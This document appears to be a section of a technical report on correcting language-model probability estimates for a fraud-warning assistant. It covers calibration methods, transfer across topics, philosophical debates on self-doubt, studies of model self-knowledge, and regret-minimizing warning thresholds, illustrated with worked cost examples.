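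Many models are overconfident on quiz questions, but *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) found that they were underconfident when forecasting news events. They hedged towards 50%, so an event with an 85% chance might get a forecast of 60%. The paper's system combines forecasts from several AI agents that search the news, then multiplies the log-odds of the result by √3 (about 1.73). On 498 questions, this lowered the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. The same multiplier would turn a stated 3% into 0.24%, but the biggest gains came from forecasts between 20% and 40% and between 60% and 80%, so the result is weak evidence about small risks.

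Alur and colleagues took their slope of √3 from a theoretical paper on combining forecasts, to avoid overfitting to their own test questions. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) later applied the same slope to a forecaster built on GPT-5.1, and the Brier score got 1.68% worse. The questions and the system's design had also changed, so the new model may not be the only reason. Whatever the cause, a developer should measure the slope again whenever the system changes.

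### How well correction works on language models

Correction can remove most of the calibration error when the new questions resemble the recorded ones. Zhao and colleagues fitted the standard methods to half of each model's stated confidences and tested them on the other half. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) in percentage points.

| Model and questions | Uncorrected | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic |
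|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, PopQA | 56.8 | 30.2 | 0.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, NQ-Open | 50.7 | 24.5 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, NQ-Open | 55.5 | 30.4 | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 17.6 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 7.8 |

On PopQA, Platt scaling left an even smaller error than the 2 points left by steering the circuit behind the model's overconfidence. Temperature scaling worked well only on MMLU. Shen found the same pattern, and the failures on the other sets fit Shen's proof. On the science questions, which Gemma 3 1B answered correctly 25.5% of the time, temperature scaling reduced the model's ECE from 68.7 points to 26.2, and Platt scaling reduced it to 3.0. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), which corrects a model's confidence and then rewrites its answer with suitable hedges, also got the best results from Platt scaling.

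Corrected confidence can have a low ECE and still be uninformative. In Shen's smallest models, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, so the corrected confidence was nearly constant.

Leading models' estimates are more useful for this kind of correction. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model stated its chance of settling open mathematical conjectures it had chosen itself. For 87 of these, its average estimate was 61.7%, but it settled only nine (10.3%). Its Brier score of 0.351 was far worse than the 0.093 it would have got by stating 10.3% every time. Still, a conjecture it settled had a higher stated chance than one it didn't about 71% of the time. Dividing the stated odds by about 14 would bring the typical estimate down to the right level and keep that ranking, though nine successes are too few to estimate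 a correction curve precisely.

Igoe, Grand and colleagues found a similar pattern with newer models in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026). They gave models biological hypotheses, such as that a certain drug lowers a gene's activity in a line of cancer cells, along with published results from related experiments. Half of the hypotheses were true. Claude Opus 5 ranked a true hypothesis above a false one 75% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 74%, but neither had a significantly better Brier score than always stating 50% would give. Their stated probabilities were mostly too low, which the intercept can correct.

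Platt scaling brought the models close to the calibration of a model that Igoe and colleagues had trained for the task, but it needed labelled examples, in this case hypotheses whose truth was already known. Telling the models to start from 50% improved calibration a little but made the ranking worse. An instruction such as "most sellers are honest" may therefore be a poor substitute for a fitted curve.

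### Using the curve on a new topic

An assistant will soon get questions on subjects where it has no track record, and a correction curve from another subject can be badly wrong there. Shen's best temperature for Qwen2.5 7B was 0.97 on science questions, where the model's confidence needed almost no correction, and 8.94 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. If a developer applied the TruthfulQA correction to fraud, a stated 3% would become 40%.

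Part of the problem is the hard-easy effect described earlier. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found it even in a model trained with rewards for calibrated confidence. The model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Calibration errors also vary by subject. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) found errors of different sizes across six MMLU subjects, including nutrition and applied ethics, among answers with a stated confidence of 90% to 100%.

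In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) fitted correction curves on an easy or a hard set of mathematics problems and applied them to the other set. They corrected the probabilities that the models assigned to the tokens of their answers, not stated confidence. For Llama 3.1 8B, a Platt curve from the easy set reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) on the hard set by 8 points, but a curve from the hard set increased the ECE on the easy set by 21. The model was heavily overconfident on the hard problems, so the curve fitted to them lowered its confidence too much on the easy ones, where it was usually right. Moving a curve between models could increase the error even more, and one from Qwen3 4B raised Llama's ECE on the easy set by 66 points.

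*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) reports the largest test of such transfers. Thirteen language models judged other models' answers in eight kinds of task, stating a probability that each answer was right. The researchers fitted curves on one task and applied them to another, for 1,176 combinations. Platt curves from the old task did harm in 34% of transfers. Temperature scaling with only 16 labelled cases from the new task did harm in 9%. Each task had 40 items, so some of the harm may come from the small samples, and nearly all the judges were small models.

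Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can guarantee calibration on a new topic without outcomes from that topic. Two groups of users can ask the same questions and get the same stated probabilities, even though the sellers one group deals with are far more dishonest. The developer can't tell the groups apart before the outcomes arrive, so any correction must be off by at least 25 points for one group in some such pair.

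Alur and colleagues got better results with more similar questions. Fitting Platt scaling on a different forecasting benchmark improved the Brier score to 0.1104, about half the improvement they got by fitting it on questions from the same benchmark (0.1071). Isotonic regression kept only about a seventh of its improvement. A flexible curve can fit quirks of the old questions that the new ones don't share.

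A developer can also give each kind of case its own correction. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) fits a separate Platt curve to each cluster of similar cases. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses one slope for all its questions and adds an offset for each of nine sources, with a penalty that keeps the offsets small. For wire transfers, the second method could use one slope for all sellers and different offsets for rental deposits and used cars.

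When a kind of case has few recorded examples, its correction can also draw on the record for all kinds. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) does this with forecasts from sources other than language models. If a kind has n recorded cases, its own curve gets a weight of n/(n + 50) and the overall curve gets the rest. With 10 rental deposit cases on record, their own curve would get a weight of 17%, and with 200 it would get 80%.

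### What to fall back on

Sometimes a stated probability carries little information, or the assistant has no record for the kind of case at hand. The corrected number should then move towards the base rate for that kind of case. The log-odds line can express this directly. If r is the base rate, then:

logit(q) = (1 − b) · logit(r) + b · logit(p)

The corrected probability equals the stated probability when b = 1 and the base rate when b = 0. If the assistant states 3% and its estimates deserve a weight of only b = 0.25, the result depends heavily on which base rate gets the other 0.75.

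| Moved towards | Corrected probability | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | Silence |
| Base rate of 0.5% | 0.8% | Silence |
| Base rate of 9% | 6.9% | Firm warning |
| 50% | 29.5% | Firm warning |

Moving the stated probability towards 0% treats ignorance as evidence that the seller is honest, while moving it towards 50% treats ignorance as evidence that about half of all sellers are thieves, which would make the assistant warn firmly about nearly everyone. Temperature scaling with T above 1 always moves probabilities towards 50%, so developers should be wary of it for rare harms unless their own track record supports it.

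If the stated probability carries no information, the discounted rule becomes a severity-only rule whose cut-offs come from the base rate. The base rate must come from similar cases. For example, the fraud rate among all online purchases would be a poor guide to the risk of fraud from a seller who sent the user an unsolicited message.

### When the correction itself is in doubt

Even a careful fit leaves some doubt about the true rate. Suppose a stated 3% could mean a true risk of 1% or of 17%, with equal chance. The costs of the three options are:

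| | If the risk is 1% | If the risk is 17% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | $80 | $1,360 | $720 |
| Note | $76 | $972 | $524 |
| Firm warning | $216 | $472 | $344 |

The last column is the same as for a risk known to be 9%, so the firm warning is best in both cases. The columns match because each cost is a fixed amount plus a multiple of the probability. For example, the average of 20 + 5,600p over the possible values of p is 20 plus 5,600 times the average p. As long as the costs are fixed, the spread of possible rates doesn't affect which warning is best.

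The developer has to average the corrected probabilities, not the slopes. Suppose the slope is equally likely to be 2/3 or 1.5, so a stated 3% corrects to either 9% or 0.5%. The average is 4.8%, and at that risk a firm warning is slightly better than a note. A developer who averaged the slopes would get 1.08, correct the 3% to 2.3%, and choose the note. Here, uncertainty about whether the assistant is overconfident or underconfident justifies a stronger warning than the stated 3% would, because the true risk can be much further above 3% than below it.

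### Asking the user first

The spread does matter if the assistant can find out more before it warns. Suppose the risk is 17% when the seller contacted the user first and 1% when the user found the seller, and each case accounts for half of the transfers. If the assistant asks who made contact, it can give a note to users who found the seller, which costs $76, and a firm warning to the others, which costs $472. The average is $274, which is $70 less than the $344 for warning everybody firmly. The question is worth asking if the user values the time and irritation at less than $70.

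If every transfer with a stated 3% fraud risk actually had the same 9% risk, and no answer could separate the frauds from the rest, asking a question would not help. A known 9% risk therefore calls for the same warning as an even chance of a 1% or 17% risk, but a question could help only in the second case, by indicating which risk applies.

The saving shrinks quickly as users' answers become less reliable. Asking the question saves $38 if the answers are right 90% of the time, and $6 if they are right 80% of the time. Below about 78%, the assistant should warn firmly whatever the user replies, so asking is pointless.

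An assistant also has to choose a useful question and give the answer the right weight. Igoe and colleagues tested both skills in biology. When models chose which experiment to run next, the researchers' trained model got about 2.5 times as much information per experiment as the best leading model. The models also tended to change their probabilities by more than the results justified. If assistants react to users' answers in the same way, a reassuring reply could make them drop a firm warning even when the note was right. Software could guard against this by using a curve fitted to past conversations that included the same question to correct the probability stated after the answer.

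Any question the system asks the user has to be about the user's own case. If the developer has too few outcomes to tell whether a stated 3% usually means 1% or 17%, the calibration curve is in doubt, and the user can't resolve that doubt without more outcomes.

### Exceptions to using the average

The argument for using the average assumes fixed costs. But if users stop heeding a firm warning after many false alarms, the warning works less well where the risk is low, so the costs vary with the rate. The developer must then work out the cost at each possible rate and average those costs.

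Many people also dislike unknown odds more than known ones, which economists call ambiguity aversion. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. The average is 4%, so a note is best, with an average cost of $244 against $264 for a firm warning. A user who dreads the worse possibility might give it a weight of 70%. That raises the weighted risk to 5.2%, so this user would prefer the firm warning. An assistant has to judge whether to apply that preference to someone who hasn't expressed it, because the extra caution costs $20 on average.

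Errors that many users share are another exception. If 1,000 sellers each have their own unknown risk, the high and low risks largely cancel out, and giving everyone a firm warning costs close to $344,000 in total. If the doubt is about the curve, all 1,000 transfers have the same rate, and the total is either $216,000 or $472,000. The average is the same, but a bank that refunds its customers might not be able to absorb the larger sum, so it could reasonably pay for more protection.

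A shared error is also easier to discover. If the fraud rate is 17%, the chance of seeing no fraud in 20 transfers is 2.4%, compared with 82% if the rate is 1%. A few dozen outcomes would usually show which rate applies. If it were 1%, the developer could replace the firm warnings with notes and save $140 on every later transfer.

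## Letting the assistant judge its own reliability

A correction curve requires data on outcomes, and an assistant has none for many of the plans users bring. A developer could instead ask the assistant how far to trust its 3% and adjust the number accordingly. The answer would be a second-order estimate, an estimate of how reliable one's own probabilities are, but it would come from the same system that produced the doubtful 3%. Philosophers have argued about whether a person should correct a judgment in this way, and recent experiments have measured whether language models can assess their own reliability well enough to do so.

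### Reading oneself like a thermometer

People often treat each other's beliefs as evidence, such as when a friend who knows cars thinks an engine is failing. The more often she is right, the stronger the evidence. White (2009), in *On treating oneself and others as thermometers*, asks whether people should treat their own beliefs the same way, as a third party would. If they should, people in a disagreement can reasonably favour their own view only if they already had reason to think themselves more reliable than the other person. White uses probability theory to suggest that this position may not be as bad as it seems.

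Calibrationism is the rule that your confidence in a judgment should equal your expected reliability, meaning the probability that the judgment is right. Schoenfield (2015), in *A Dilemma for Calibrationism*, gives the example of a pilot flying to Hawaii who works out that there is enough fuel. Ground control then radios that the plane's altitude carries a high risk of hypoxia, an oxygen shortage that impairs reasoning, and that people who do such calculations at this height are right only half the time. Many people feel that the pilot should now be 50% confident of having enough fuel. If ground control had said 60%, the pilot's confidence should be 60%.

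Calibrationists add to this rule that people must estimate their reliability without relying on the reasoning in question. Otherwise, a cocky pilot could accept the message and still say, "I've done the sums, there is enough fuel, and that's what I concluded, so this must be one of the times I got it right." An assistant that defends its 3% estimate by repeating that the seller has a professional website makes the same mistake. It needs independent evidence of its reliability, such as how well language models usually judge sellers of this kind.

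Philosophers call the radio message higher-order evidence because it concerns how well the pilot reads the evidence. It doesn't change the fuel gauge readings, and it applies only to the pilot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* points out that an engineer on the ground who reached the same conclusion from the same readings would have no reason to give up that conclusion. The entry also describes Christensen's view that the pilot must set the readings aside, even though this may mean giving good evidence less weight than it deserves.

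### Schoenfield's dilemma and other objections

Suppose the pilot is 60% reliable and concludes that there is enough fuel, but the readings show that there isn't. One version of calibrationism assigns 60% confidence to the pilot's judgment ("enough fuel"), and the other assigns it to whatever the evidence supports ("not enough fuel"). Sliwa and Horowitz discuss principles of both kinds under the names Guess Calibration and Evidential Calibration and, as Christensen notes, endorse Evidential Calibration. Schoenfield rejects both versions.

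Schoenfield objects that the judgment version makes it too easy to count as rational. Someone who sees a coin land heads 100 times and concludes that tails is due has reasoned badly. But this person may have an excellent record with simple questions about coins, and their high confidence would then be rational under the judgment version. A defender could apply the rule only to people with positive evidence of their reliability. Schoenfield answers that people nearly always have such evidence, and that any standard strict enough to exclude this person's good record would also exclude the bad records that calibrationists want people to take into account.

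A defender could also weaken the rule, so that matching your reliability is necessary but not sufficient for a rational belief. Then somebody who has judged badly may have no rational belief open to them. The evidence version avoids these problems, but Schoenfield finds it unmotivated. If a pilot who is 60% reliable concludes that there is enough fuel, that reliability doesn't explain why the pilot should become 60% confident that there isn't.

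Software can apply only the judgment version, because it has the assistant's estimate but can't separately check what the evidence supports. This makes Schoenfield's complaint a practical problem. If 91% of an assistant's "not a fraud" verdicts are right and it therefore states a 9% risk for every seller it believes honest, its estimates are calibrated, but users can't tell from them which of those sellers are riskier. A correction curve avoids this by measuring reliability separately for each stated probability.

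Lasonen-Aarnio (2014) doubts that evidence about one's own reasoning has this kind of authority. If the readings in fact support "enough fuel", the pilot should believe it under one sound rule but suspend judgment under another because of the hypoxia risk. She considers whether a single master rule or a ranking of the rules could settle the conflict, finds problems with both, and concludes that a belief can be rational even when its holder has strong evidence that it isn't.

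The usual reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Feldman, is that the pilot would then have to believe "there is enough fuel, but my evidence doesn't support that", which can't be both true and reasonable. A developer doesn't need to settle this, because a warning has to work on average whether or not the belief behind it is rational. Even if one pilot ignores the radio message and turns out to be right, half of the pilots who do the same are wrong, and that error rate determines how often such pilots run out of fuel.

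### Reliable at what, and in which cases?

Isaacs (2021) argues in *The Fallacy of Calibrationism* that calibrationism relies on the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of ignoring how common something is. Fraud detection shows how large this mistake can be. Suppose 50 of 10,000 transfers of $8,000 go to frauds, and an assistant correctly classifies 90% of the frauds and 90% of the honest sellers.

| Assistant's verdict | Frauds | Honest sellers | Actual risk of fraud | Risk if confidence is set to 90% |
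|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Fraud" | 45 | 995 | 4.3% | 90% |
| "Honest" | 5 | 8,955 | 0.06% | 10% |

An assistant that set its confidence at 90% to match its reliability would firmly warn every user, including those whose sellers it believes are honest. For those 8,960 users, a firm warning costs about $201 each, compared with about $4.50 for silence.

A calibrationist can reply that the assistant should ask how often it is right when it says "honest", which is 99.94% of the time. That answers the objection, but it shows that the assistant has no single level of reliability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Self-Doubt* treats a calibration curve as specific to a person, a proposition and an occasion, and adds that reliability varies with the method used. Statisticians call the choice of which cases to count the reference class problem.

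If an assistant has no track record, how it classifies a question can determine how strongly it warns the user. Suppose it believes a seller is honest. If it treats this as an everyday shopping question, it might claim to be right 99% of the time, which implies a 1% risk and calls for a note. If it treats it as a question of spotting a professional fraudster, it might claim only 90%, which implies a 10% risk and calls for a firm warning.

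A narrower class fits the case better, but a developer can check the claim only if the class contains enough outcomes. The developer can also stop narrowing the class once that no longer changes the warning. If the risk is 6% for private sellers overall and between 5% and 9% for every kind of private seller, the user should get a firm warning whichever kind the seller is. If there are no outcomes, the developer can at least fix the class in advance, for example "first payments to private sellers", and ask the same question each time, so that a favorable description of the case can't change the answer.

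The class of judgments an assistant assesses also can't be too broad. Schoenfield discusses Elga's argument that some questions about reliability have no answer because a person would have to set aside too many beliefs to judge them. These may include how reliable someone is about the external world as a whole, or about all of morality. Similarly, an assistant that had to ignore everything it has learned about people would have little basis for estimating how well it judges them.

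### Estimates about estimates

If the assistant's 3% needs checking, so does its opinion that the 3% is too low, and so does its opinion of that opinion. Philosophers meet this regress even when they allow an ideal adviser. One proposal in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry is to adopt whatever probability a maximally rational person would have in your situation. In symbols, where P is your probability, P′ is the adviser's and q is the claim in question:

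P(q | P′ is ideal) = P′(q)

But the adviser may not be certain that she is ideal. She would then correct her own view towards those of other candidates, and the equation would tell you to adopt a probability that she doesn't fully trust. Elga's amended version uses the probability she would have if she were sure of her status:

P(q | P′ is ideal) = P′(q | P′ is ideal)

No assistant has such an adviser, and self-doubt could also make its statements inconsistent. The same entry shows that someone who knows their own beliefs can't coherently be over 99% sure of a claim while giving more than a 5% chance that their near-certainty is mistaken. An assistant that states a 0.5% risk of fraud and adds that there is a 10% chance it is wrong about this seller gives two different probabilities for the same event. Software can avoid this by treating the assistant like White's thermometer, with the 0.5%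 as a reading and the 10% as information about the instrument, and acting on a single corrected number.

The regress can also stop once more doubt wouldn't change the warning. Suppose the assistant estimates a 3% risk but thinks there is a probability x that the true risk is 9%. The average risk is then 3% plus x times six points, which exceeds the 4.5% threshold whenever x is above 25%. If the assistant is unsure about x and thinks it equally likely to be 30% or 70%, the average is 50%, so the firm warning is still right. If the threshold is fixed, doubts at every level can be averaged into a single value of x, and the developer needs to know only whether that value is above 25%.

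This arithmetic doesn't make x accurate. An assistant that is overconfident about sellers may also be overconfident when it estimates its own reliability, and a third or fourth estimate would come from the same source. Only outside information, such as outcomes, can correct an error that affects all of its estimates.

### Do models know their own strengths?

The simulated estimator of Xia and colleagues scored well using only the difficulty of each question. A language model's confidence could likewise reflect which questions are hard rather than what the model itself can do. Moran and Whiting (2026) tried to separate the two in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*. They define individuated metacognition as a model's ability to judge its own chance of answering a particular question correctly, in a way specific to that model and without attempting the question first.

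Researchers asked 20 models from seven developers to say yes or no to whether they could answer questions from six collections covering facts, academic subjects, law, mathematics and scientific programming. They then checked whether each model could answer. Their statistical analysis assumes that each model has a hidden, continuous sense of how hard a question is, and says yes when the question seems easier than its own cut-off. On the factual questions, one shared scale of difficulty explained most of the variation, meaning the models mostly agreed about which questions were hard but differed in how readily they said yes.

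The decisive test compares two models on the same question. If one predicts that it can answer and the other predicts that it can't, the confident one should do better if the models' predictions reflect their actual strengths. Moran and Whiting measured this with a correlation that runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means the disagreements don't predict which model does better. It averaged 0.037 on the factual questions and 0.025 on one of the two mathematics sets. Even these small values came mainly from pairs in which one model was much better overall. Among models of similar accuracy, the correlation disappeared.

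The other mathematics set was an exception, with an average of 0.072 that persisted among models of similar accuracy. But the effect came from pairs of one reasoning model and one ordinary model, and the reasoning models were often solving the problem before saying whether they could. Moran and Whiting exclude this from self-knowledge, but a developer needn't care how a model arrives at a good estimate. However, this method doesn't carry over to warnings about a seller's honesty, which a model can't work out and check by reasoning alone.

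Knowing which questions are hard could still be useful if the models judged difficulty accurately. On the factual questions, the shared scale of confidence had a correlation of 0.59 with the shared scale of performance. The correlation fell to 0.23 after the researchers removed questions on which nearly all models agreed or nearly all did equally well or badly. The models therefore judge difficulty less accurately on contested questions, where a second-order estimate would be most useful.

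Moran and Whiting also picked a typical model for each collection, asked it for its yes or no 20 times, and used the share of yes answers as its confidence. They compared this with the average answer of all the models and with a simple classifier that used features of the question and of the model's written reasoning about its confidence, such as the number of words like "maybe" and "wait". The table shows how often each method ranked a question the model got right above one it got wrong, where chance would give 50%.

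| Questions | Model | Its own confidence | Average of all models | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Gemini Flash | 47% | 53% | 79% |
| Mathematics (MATH) | GPT-4o | 63% | 74% | 70% |
| Academic subjects | GPT-4o | 63% | 63% | 71% |
| Scientific programming | Llama 3.1 70B | 59% | 66% | 54% |
| Mathematics (Omni-MATH) | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 66% | 73% | 62% |
| Facts | Claude 3 Haiku | 62% | 75% | 66% |
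| Facts | GPT-4o | 73% | 75% | 68% |

In nearly every row, the average of all models' estimates predicted a model's performance better than the model's own estimate did. A developer without a track record might therefore learn more by asking several models about a seller than by asking one model about itself. Averaging improves the ranking of cases, but the estimates could still all be too high or too low. The classifier's results suggest that a model's reasoning contains signs of doubt that its yes-or-no answer leaves out, but training the classifier requires questions with known answers.

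These results rest mostly on single yes-or-no answers, which show less than a percentage would. The researchers also removed background passages from some questions, which may have made a few unanswerable. None of the questions concerned the reliability of a risk estimate. Still, if an assistant says it is poor at judging private sellers, the most likely explanation is that it has learned that such judgments are hard for language models. It might say the same after an update that made it much better or much worse.

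### Training a model to assess itself

Developers can also train a model to state its confidence more accurately. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B extra training on academic questions, school mathematics and trivia. They sampled ten answers to each question and counted how many matched the most common one. They looked up how often answers with that level of agreement were right, and trained the model to state that figure.

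The training worked very well on new questions of the same kinds. GPT-4.1-mini's expected calibration error (ECE) on school mathematics fell from 75 points to 4, and its score for ranking right answers above wrong ones rose from 53% to 76%. The researchers then tested the models on three subjects that the training had left out. One group of models had practised only on single questions, while another had also practised saying which of two questions they were more likely to get right. The table gives GPT-4.1-mini's ranking score, followed by its ECE.

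| New subject | Before training | Single questions only | Both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 67%, 10 points | 73%, 18 points | 76%, 13 points |
| Medicine | 71%, 23 points | 75%, 18 points | 79%, 15 points |
| Law | 58%, 33 points | 63%, 20 points | 66%, 15 points |

The ranking improved a little on every new subject. Calibration improved in medicine and law but got worse on common misconceptions, where the error was already small. Even in the best result, the error of 13 points is far too large for a choice that depends on whether a risk is 3% or 9%.

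The skill also didn't carry over between tasks. Training on single questions didn't improve the comparisons, and training on comparisons didn't improve the stated percentages. Training on both helped GPT-4.1-mini with both, but it left Llama slightly worse at comparisons than training on comparisons alone did. This matters for second-order estimates because judging the reliability of one's own risk estimates is yet another task, so a model that has learned to say how sure it is of an answer may not have learned to say how far off its 3% risk estimate could be.

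Steyvers and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1-mini to state how often its answers agreed with each other, without adjusting that figure to match how often such answers were right. The model ranked its answers about as well as before, but its ECE was between 23 and 40 points, compared with 4 to 8 for the full method. Self-agreement was enough to rank the answers, but matching the stated confidence to accuracy required questions with known answers.

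Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, aimed at something else, which they call faithful calibration. A model is faithful if the confidence it states matches how consistently it gives the same answer when sampled repeatedly, whether or not the answer is right. During training, the model attaches a confidence to each sentence of its answer, and the researchers work out the share of sentences, F, whose confidence is close to the measured consistency. The model also has to predict this share. Its prediction, G, earns a score of:

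Z = 1 − (G − F)²

If half of an answer's sentences are faithful and the model predicts 90%, Z is 0.84. When an answer's faithfulness is above average, training multiplies the faithfulness part of its signal by 1 + Z. The multiplier would be 1.84 for this answer if it were above average, compared with 2 for a perfect prediction. The model therefore learns most from good answers whose quality it also judged correctly.

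After training on 2,000 questions from one factual set, the models did well on ten sets that included mathematics and long answers. On a faithfulness scale from 0 to 1, Qwen3 8B rose from 0.54 to 0.83, and Llama 3.1 8B from 0.60 to 0.84. The same training without the prediction score left Qwen at 0.51 and Llama at 0.77. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with prompts designed to help them, scored 0.61 and 0.70. Liu and colleagues caution that better self-assessment of this kind isn't the same as broad metacognitive awareness. The largest models they trained had only eight billion parameters.

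A faithful confidence estimate can still be wrong. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend training models for consistency partly because developers can often do so without any outside source of truth. For warnings, this is also the weakness, because consistency can't reveal an error that a model makes every time. Faithfulness would still help a developer who has data on some outcomes, because a correction curve works best when an estimate means the same thing from one case to the next.

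### Telling the user that the estimate is poor

An assistant could also leave the 3% and the note unchanged and tell the user that the estimate is unreliable. This avoids guessing a correction, and the user may be able to ask a bank or a friend. The disclosure doesn't have to depend on the assistant's judgment of its own reliability, because a developer knows which kinds of cases have no track record and software can add it to those.

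Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment, on health information, in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*. They divided 500 American adults into five groups. One group saw only the usual line "AI can make mistakes" below a chatbot's answers. The other four first went through a series of cards describing risks of language models, with example conversations. The cards presented the risks in general or specifically for health, with or without an explanation of how the models work. All participants then read the same five scripted health conversations.

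The cards reduced average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, a moderate effect, and the health-specific cards reduced it more than the general ones. People's confidence about when to rely on a language model was 3.97 without the cards and 3.85 with them, a difference small enough to be chance. Explaining how the models work had no clear effect on either measure. Many participants commented that they would verify important information, but they rarely said what they would check or how.

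The cards affected participants differently. Without them, participants who knew least about language models trusted the models most and were surest about when to use them. The cards lowered trust most in this group, which is a point in favour of disclosure. With the cards, only participants who already knew more became more confident in their decisions, and those who least enjoy analytical thinking became less confident. These comparisons were exploratory, and the knowledge test had only two questions.

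The cards made people less inclined to prefer a chatbot over a web search for medical questions and for help with a disability, but not for emotional companionship. A disclosure about fraud estimates might therefore work differently from one about health. The cards also described language models in general, whereas a notice on the wire transfer would concern one number. The researchers asked how confident people felt but did not test whether their decisions were right.

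In the wire transfer example, at a true risk of 9%, a note with a disclosure would have to prevent 55% of the losses instead of 30% to match the firm warning, assuming the disclosure costs the user nothing extra. The disclosure could also make the note less effective, because a user who hears that the assistant is unreliable may take its mention of fraud less seriously. If the note then prevented only 20% of the losses, its cost would rise from $524 to $596.

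The user also can't tell from "My estimate may be wrong" whether the 3% is too low or too high. If the developer knows which, the discounted rule can adjust the warning so the user doesn't have to correct for the error. If not, the disclosure should at least include how large the risk could be and what to check: "I'd guess about 3 in 100, but I have no record for sellers like this, and it could be three times that. Before you pay, call your bank and ask whether the name on the account matches the seller's." Zhou and colleagues likewise recommend pairing a disclosed risk with a concrete response, and judging such messages by whether people check other sources or consult an expert.

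## Choosing the warning when only a limit on the error is known

A developer may be fairly sure how far off an assistant's probabilities could be, even without a correction curve or a reason to trust the assistant's assessment of its own reliability. Suppose the fraud rate among transfers with a stated 3% chance of fraud is within six percentage points of 3%. The true rate could then be anywhere from 0% to 9%. The robust rule needs only the six-point limit. It sets the warning threshold to minimize the worst mistake the limit allows.

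### The smallest worst regret

Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, worked out the rule for medical treatment. In their example, treatment is worthwhile when a patient's risk is above 5%, because it does 19 times as much good to a patient who needs it as harm to one who doesn't. Suppose a model puts one patient's risk at 4%. If the model is calibrated, the doctor shouldn't treat, but if it understates the risk, the doctor will regret not treating. Lowering the threshold to 3% would get this patient treated, but the doctor would regret treating if the model overstates the risk.

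The regret of a threshold is how much more benefit the best threshold, judged in hindsight, would have brought. For each threshold, Rothblum and Yona find the largest regret over every combination of model and patient group with a calibration error of at most α, and they choose the threshold for which this largest regret is smallest. Hu and Wu's calibration decision loss instead fixes the forecaster and takes the worst case over decisions.

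With perfect calibration, the usual threshold leaves no regret, but a small calibration error can make it do much more harm than good. Suppose a treatment is worthwhile only when a patient's risk is above 99%, and a model gives every patient a risk of 100% when the true risk is 95%. That threshold implies that a needless treatment does 99 times as much harm as a needed one does good. Treating 100 such patients would therefore bring, on average, 95 units of benefit and 495 units of harm.

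Let t be the usual threshold, such as the 4.5% above which a firm warning beats a note, and let α limit the maximum calibration error (MCE), the largest gap at any stated probability. For values of t up to 50%, Rothblum and Yona's result comes to:

robust threshold = max(0, min(t, 2t − α))

The next table applies it to the $8,000 transfer.

| Largest possible error | Firm warning above a stated risk of | Worst regret per transfer | Worst regret with the threshold left at 4.5% |
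|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 4.5% | $120 | $120 |
| 4.5 points | 4.5% | $180 | $180 |
| 6 points | 3% | $180 | $240 |
| 8 points | 1% | $180 | $320 |
| 9 points | 0% | $180 | $360 |

If the limit on the error is 4.5 points or less, the assistant can compare its stated probability with the usual threshold. Above 4.5 points, the threshold falls by one point for each extra point in the limit, and at nine points or more, every user gets a firm warning.

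### Why the threshold falls

Two thresholds lead to different warnings only for users whose stated probability lies between them. The regret is therefore a weighted sum of the losses on those users and can't exceed the largest of those losses. Moving all users to the stated probability with the largest loss never lowers the regret, and it keeps the MCE within the limit. Rothblum and Yona therefore need to consider only assistants that state the same probability for every user.

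Such an assistant can cause two kinds of loss. If its number is exactly at the threshold, everyone gets a note, but the true risk could be α higher. If its number is just above the threshold, everyone gets a firm warning, but the true risk could be α lower. When α is three points, these losses are equal at a threshold of 4.5%. Moving the threshold in either direction would make one of them larger, so 4.5% is the best choice.

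However, the two worst-case losses are no longer equal once α exceeds 4.5 points, because a probability can't fall below 0%. With α at six points and the threshold at 4.5%, a note could go to users whose true risk is 10.5%, at an extra cost of $240 each. A firm warning can waste at most $180 more than a note, even if every seller is honest. Lowering the threshold to 3% limits the true risk of users who get a note to 9%, which makes both worst-case losses $180.

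Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, describe a shorter argument that Manski published in 2018. If a doctor knows only that a risk lies in some range, the aggressive treatment has the smallest worst-case regret whenever the midpoint of the range is above the threshold. Applying this rule to each stated probability reproduces the thresholds in the table. With α at six points, a stated 10% means a range from 4% to 16%, and the midpoint is still 10%. A stated 3% means a range from 0% to 9%, since a risk can't be negative, and the midpoint is 4.5%. Any stated probability above 3% calls for a firm warning.

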